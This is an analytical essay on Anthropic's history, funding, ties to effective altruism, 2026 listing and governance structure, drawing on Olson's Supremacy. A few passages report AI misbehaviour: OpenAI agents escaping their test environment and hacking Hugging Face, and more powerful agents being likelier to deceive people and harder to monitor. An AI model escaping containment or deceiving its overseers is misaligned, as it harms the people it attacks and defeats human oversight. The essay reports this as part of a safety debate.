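GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. Amodei led this work. Some researchers at OpenAI wanted to increase the size gradually, but he wanted to train the new model on all ten thousand of the specialized chips that Microsoft was about to supply. In January 2020, he and three others who later co-founded Anthropic helped write a paper on "scaling laws", which showed how a model's performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Competitors could read it as advice to build bigger models.

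There was a safety argument for doing this. Amodei's team wanted to train models on people's judgments of their answers, which required a model good enough at language for its answers to be worth judging. He also argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible without releasing the result immediately, because the lab would gain a lead over less careful rivals and could use it to make the model safe. If OpenAI didn't scale up, he argued, someone else soon would.

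The last of these claims looks doubtful for 2020. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, but its executives turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and they changed course only after ChatGPT. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and rival labs took notice. OpenAI was already using some of whatever lead Amodei had gained to sell a product.

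His plan depended on the people who controlled the release holding back when it mattered, and he had come to think he couldn't rely on them. *Gods and Demons* describes his position as accelerating the development of AI while restraining its adoption. Leaving to build equally powerful models elsewhere was consistent with that position, which makes the departure more coherent than the critics allow. But it did nothing to slow the race he had helped to start, and it added another competitor. Olson reports that Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first backers, later regretted having encouraged so much competition, which may have made AI more dangerous.

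Olson acknowledges that Amodei led the language work and had to admit that Microsoft was providing computing power he could not have found elsewhere. She treats this as a source of unease for him, but it is also the best reason to doubt that the split was between cautious people and reckless ones, since both sides wanted to build bigger models quickly.

### What FTX bought

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large round of investment, in 2021. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about AI, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried did not invest until April 2022, when he put in about $500 million, or 86 percent, of the $580 million Anthropic raised. Olson says that he and the other young FTX founders came to Amodei through their shared interest in effective altruism. She names Nishad Singh and Caroline Ellison as smaller investors and calls both co-founders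 of FTX, although Ellison actually ran Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

Bankman-Fried could profit from the $500 million investment if Anthropic grew, but the shares were non-voting, so he couldn't use them to choose its directors or overrule its managers.

Much of the money Bankman-Fried invested belonged to FTX's customers. Peter Easton, an accounting professor who traced their deposits, testified at the trial that customers' money had consistently paid for FTX's donations, in part or in full, as Morris recounts in *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*. Prosecutors said customers' money had also paid for the Anthropic shares. They asked the judge to stop the defense from telling jurors how much the shares had risen since, arguing that the money was stolen even if the investment made a profit.

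When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the shares passed to the managers of its bankruptcy, who had to recover money for FTX's creditors. By early 2024 the stake was just under 8 percent of Anthropic. The estate agreed in March 2024 to sell about two-thirds of it to some two dozen buyers for $884 million, and sold the rest by June for $452 million. The sales totaled $1.336 billion, about 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid, which made the stake one of the estate's most successful assets.

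The estate could have made far more by waiting. It sold its shares at prices that valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion, and by the time of Hagey's report in To Vima the company was worth more than $300 billion. Eight percent of $300 billion is $24 billion, although later share issues would have reduced the percentage. But the managers had creditors to pay, and no one should expect a bankruptcy estate to hold a private technology stock in the hope that its price will rise.

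Olson says less about this than one might expect. In chapter 14 she remarks that nobody knew how likely Bankman-Fried thought an AI catastrophe was, but that he cared enough about AI safety to put $500 million into Anthropic. An investment is weaker evidence of concern than a donation, because the investor hopes to profit. Bankman-Fried was also spending widely. In the same chapter, Olson reports that William MacAskill texted Musk in early 2022 to suggest that Bankman-Fried might contribute $8 billion to buying Twitter, sixteen times his investment in Anthropic. Musk asked whether MacAskill could vouch for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill said he could.

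The investment shows who was willing to fund a lab like Anthropic in early 2022, when it was about a year old and had no product on the market. Almost all of its largest round came from people close to effective altruism, so the movement's money probably helped Anthropic grow bigger and faster than it otherwise would have. An investor can have influence even without votes, because a company that has just received 86 percent of a funding round from one man has reason to keep him happy.

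None of this shows that Anthropic knew about the fraud. Bankman-Fried concealed it from FTX's customers and investors. Singh and Ellison knew about it, and both pleaded guilty. They were shareholders in Anthropic but had no part in running it.

Former colleagues of Bankman-Fried have said that in 2018 they and others warned MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, about his duplicity and business ethics. One of the people said to have been warned later wrote that he did not remember this warning and could find no sign of it in his email. These claims are awkward for the wider circle, but even if the warnings were given exactly as described, they came a year before FTX existed and concerned Bankman-Fried's character. They might have been a good reason to refuse his money, if anyone had passed them on to Anthropic.

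### How close was Anthropic to effective altruism?

Olson writes that many of the staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were effective altruists. She gives no number, and her best evidence is the personal ties surrounding Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, lived with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Daniela. Olson says, apparently wrongly, that Daniela was working at OpenAI too. Hagey writes that Daniela was at the payments company Stripe in 2016 and joined OpenAI the year after her wedding, which took place in 2017. Dario's position was still enough to create a conflict of interest.

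Anthropic has other ties to effective altruism. Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income, and he wrote a guest post for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee who was once married to MacAskill, was the 67th to sign. In 2025 the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic but can elect some of its directors. Another trustee had been a managing director of GiveWell. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025.

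That year, Wired asked Daniela Amodei about the connection. She said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

Many effective altruists were annoyed. They listed the ties above and pointed to the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said both were excited about effective altruism. Some thought it unfair to use a wedding page against her. Others replied that a person with this much power over a dangerous technology should expect it, and that evasiveness about something so easy to check made Anthropic harder to trust on larger matters.

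Daniela Amodei's claim to have no special knowledge of effective altruism is hard to take seriously, because she is married to a founder of two of its main institutions. She can fairly say that she doesn't identify with the movement, and people do change their minds in eight years. But the most likely explanation for her distancing herself is that the name had become a liability. According to *Gods and Demons*, many people in the technology industry dropped the label soon after FTX collapsed, while the movement's networks, values and vocabulary remained.

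Askell's answer is easier to defend. An Anthropic employee who calls himself an effective altruist joined the argument and said the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large business, but far less close than an effective altruist organization. That sounds about right. He also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists, including people who think the founders should never have built GPT-3.

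This complicates Olson's picture of a closed circle. The circle supplied Anthropic's early money and many of its staff, but not all its members approved of the result, and some have publicly criticized it for years. The critics' independence may become harder to maintain. Anthropic's co-founders have reportedly pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, though Daniela Amodei's pledge, at least, is not legally binding. If much of that money goes to causes the movement favors, groups that criticize Anthropic could be hoping for grants from its founders.

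## Did Anthropic escape the commercial pressures that Olson describes?

Shortform's summary of *Supremacy* mentions the investments that Google and Amazon made in Anthropic in 2023. Amazon's $1.3 billion was only the first part of a larger commitment. *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023) puts that first part at $1.25 billion and describes Amazon's cloud business as scrambling to stay relevant, so Amazon needed a partner too.

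The summary lists both investments beside Microsoft's in OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic was going the same way as OpenAI. But Olson's thesis is about Altman and Hassabis, who, as she told Keen On America, "both ended up helping to enrich and extend the power" of the largest technology companies. Readers who apply it to Anthropic are drawing their own inference. Her 2026 columns discuss Anthropic directly, and the two main ones, published seven months apart, reach quite different conclusions.

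### From "cult of safety" to "impossible ideal"

In *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* (February 2026), Olson tried to explain how a company of about 2,000 people had launched more than 30 products and features in one month. A new legal tool from Anthropic had apparently just set off a $300 billion fall in software and financial shares. She argued that Anthropic's safety mission makes it faster, because staff who share a purpose avoid the internal friction that slows Google and Microsoft. Boris Cherny, a lead engineer, told her, "We exist to make AI safe." Amodei speaks to staff at length twice a month, in sessions known as Dario Vision Quests.

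She also thought safety helped sales. Researchers at Scale AI had ranked Anthropic's models among the most honest, meaning they were more likely to admit ignorance than to invent an answer, which business customers value. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, had reported two months earlier that the emphasis on safety was winning over big companies. Olson called Anthropic's persistence with safety unusual in an industry where obligations to investors tend to take over. But Anthropic was then raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, and she expected the pressure to put growth ahead of safety to intensify. She left open whether the company's culture could withstand it.

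Olson's explanation for Anthropic's speed is plausible but hard to separate from a simpler one in the same column, a narrow focus that a company with no mission could also have chosen. Sebastian Mallaby, who was about to publish a book on DeepMind, agreed that a noble cause can make people work better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had concentrated on a very good coding tool and on business customers, while OpenAI pursued several markets at once.

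The safety that customers pay for is also mostly reliability. A law firm wants a model that doesn't invent cases, but has no particular reason to pay extra for a lower chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's sales show that reliability pays, but not whether the company would give up money to make catastrophe less likely.

By September, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, had warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Amodei responded with an essay proposing that AI companies slow down their most advanced research.

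Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, found the essay vague. Amodei's most concrete proposal was to have outside auditors work inside the companies. She wrote that if he truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI agents build their own successors. Amodei has long defended a "race to the top", the theory that a leading company with high safety standards pushes its rivals to match them. Olson now called this "probably an impossible ideal from the start", because more powerful agents are more likely to deceive people and harder to monitor.

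In February Olson had worried that Anthropic might lose its mission, but in September she doubted that anyone could carry it out, in which case a company faithful to it could still be dangerous. Her view of the danger had changed even more since 2023, when she wrote that computer scientists tended to agree the chance of AI wiping out humanity was tiny. Now she wanted a company to give up its main research program because of the risk. The recent incidents gave her a fair reason to change her mind.

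Olson's remedy, that Anthropic halt on its own, is harder to defend. Her best precedent is the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called in 1974 on certain gene-splicing experiments. But the biologists stopped together, which is closer to the coordinated slowdown Amodei wanted than to one company stopping alone. Olson also argued that a halt need not ruin Anthropic, which could take on "the more boring role of IT provider", because much of the future value lies in helping businesses use existing models. The company's recent results make that argument look optimistic.

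### Growth and the stock market listing

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier, but its quarterly growth had slowed to about 45 percent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's prospectus, links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals'. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth, a company that stopped improving its models would probably lose customers quickly unless its rivals stopped too.

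Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it wasn't short of cash. The pressure to grow comes mainly from these commitments, which Anthropic chose to make and can't pay for without far more revenue.

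Anthropic's two big investors of 2023 have since invested much more. According to *The $73 Billion Hedge* (scenarica, 2026), Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, three-quarters of it conditional on performance milestones, and Amazon increased its commitment to $33 billion. Google also agreed to provide five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion sold by existing shareholders. When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriting banks had taken another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, including money from a private sale at the same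 time. Google bought about $10 billion of stock. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance it, bought about $1 billion.

Google is therefore an investor, a supplier and a competitor. Anthropic's dependence on Google resembles OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, but Anthropic has two large partners and can use each as leverage against the other. Anthropic also gave Amazon and Google a class of stock without votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If Google influences Anthropic, it will probably do so through the supply of computing power.

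The best evidence that pressure has changed Anthropic's conduct concerns its research. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Six weeks earlier, Olson had asked Amodei to halt that work. Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company, but it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Companies have legal reasons to emphasize competitive threats in a prospectus, because investors can sue over omitted risks. Still, Anthropic's promise doesn't require it to slow down until every rival agrees to do the same.

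Olson also reports that competition had led both Anthropic and OpenAI to obscure details of how their models process information, which makes the models harder to monitor. In a race to the top, Anthropic's openness would have pushed OpenAI to be more open. Altman agreed with Amodei in September about slowing down and said that OpenAI would not go public that year, but Anthropic went ahead two months later.

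### Where Anthropic refused

The best evidence that Anthropic resisted commercial pressure is its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

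Anthropic put military business at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms, fought the government in court and went to the stock market while under an official security warning. It could presumably have avoided this by accepting the terms. But it could afford the loss, since its revenue grew twelvefold over the year anyway. The dispute was about how a customer may use Claude. Anthropic was willing to sell to the military within those two limits, and refusing did not require it to build less powerful models or build them more slowly.

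The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to Olson's concern, because Anthropic held back the model itself. In April 2026 it cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and offered it only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software first. The caution had some basis. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

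But the delay was short. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The company gave up about two months of wider sales, and in return it got favorable attention and gave large organizations an early look at a product they might later buy. This is still restraint, but it's weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute, because caution and marketing would have led to much the same decision.

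### Who can stop the company?

DeepMind never got the independent board that Google had promised it. OpenAI's board did have legal control, and used it to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than fears about safety. Even so, the episode showed that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and still be unable to keep him out.

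Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This structure allows but does not require directors to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025. Anthropic's share structure is more unusual. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, sets out five classes of stock.

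| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

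The trust appoints four of the seven directors. Through a special share, the founders elect the other three and decide most other shareholder votes, and issuing more stock can't dilute that share. Lichtenberg notes that the founders would keep this control even if they gave away 98 percent of their shares. Ordinary investors have almost no say, nor do Google and Amazon. Hassabis spent years trying to get a similar arrangement from Google.

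The structure does much less to restrain the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, though presumably only through the directors it appoints. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

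The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. The original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written shortly before the listing, loops (2026) found no such override in the company's charter and assumed that the unpublished trust agreement contains one. Mowshowitz writes that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

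Employees helped defeat OpenAI's board by revolting, but at Anthropic they would have a formal vote. This could protect the mission if staff are as devoted to it as Olson found in February, since the founders can't overrule the trust without them. But employees who came for the money might readily vote with founders who wanted to move faster. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reports that Amodei worries about this because some new hires don't seem to have joined for the mission. Whether the culture can last, as Olson asks, therefore affects who controls the company as well as how fast it works.

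The choice of trustees matters too. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair, since none of the four made a career in AI safety. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

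OpenAI now has a clearer safeguard than Anthropic in one respect. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. However, many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar at UCLA, doubts that they can ignore the prospect of profits. Anthropic's trustees have less reason to want a release, but they can't prevent one as directly.

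The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders couldn't replace the whole board at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would be the most powerful group in the company once the founders' share is gone. But this could be decades away, and Olson is worried about decisions the founders will make in the next few years.

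### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic defends its position by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. A company that stopped would lose its influence over rivals and governments, and less careful companies would carry on. On this view, it's better for a safety-minded company to be among the leaders, where it can study the most powerful models and set standards that others have to meet.

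The first part of this argument looks right. Anthropic's weak quarter suggests that customers would move to its competitors. Its refusals had force only because it was a leader. The Pentagon would have had little reason to fight over a second-rate model, and only a company with an unusually good hacking model could give others time to prepare for it. But being at the frontier speeds up the race, as GPT-3 did, so the argument works only if Anthropic uses its influence well enough to make up for that.

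Critics who share the founders' fears focus on that condition. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), summarizes the companies' defense as saying that they can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. He is not sure whether building the technology under these conditions is wrong. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the conditions, and that Anthropic's leaders don't. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. The closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

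Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the prospectus, which he found mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. He also has doubts about its lobbying. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of an AI bill that the company had written. He judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. That is a poor result if Anthropic is supposed to use its position to get better rules for everyone.

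Others think the money has compromised the company more deeply. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, charges that the listing and the speed of the technology bring closer the catastrophe Anthropic claims to be averting. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralyzed him at Anthropic three years earlier, before the listing. One person's memory doesn't prove much about a company, but the phrase fits the incentives. Someone who expects AI to be both dangerous and enormously profitable has two reasons to build it first, and can't easily tell which one is motivating them.

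Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking stands at substantial cost, but thinks it can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. His judgment depends on how hard the safety problem is. He sees value in having Anthropic at the frontier if careful engineering and good intentions can solve the problem, but if it is much harder than that, being more careful than OpenAI may not help much. By September Olson was close to the more pessimistic view. She thought the dangers of trying to design superintelligent systems might "simply be too great", an objection that can't be resolved by changing how a company arranges its shares and trustees.
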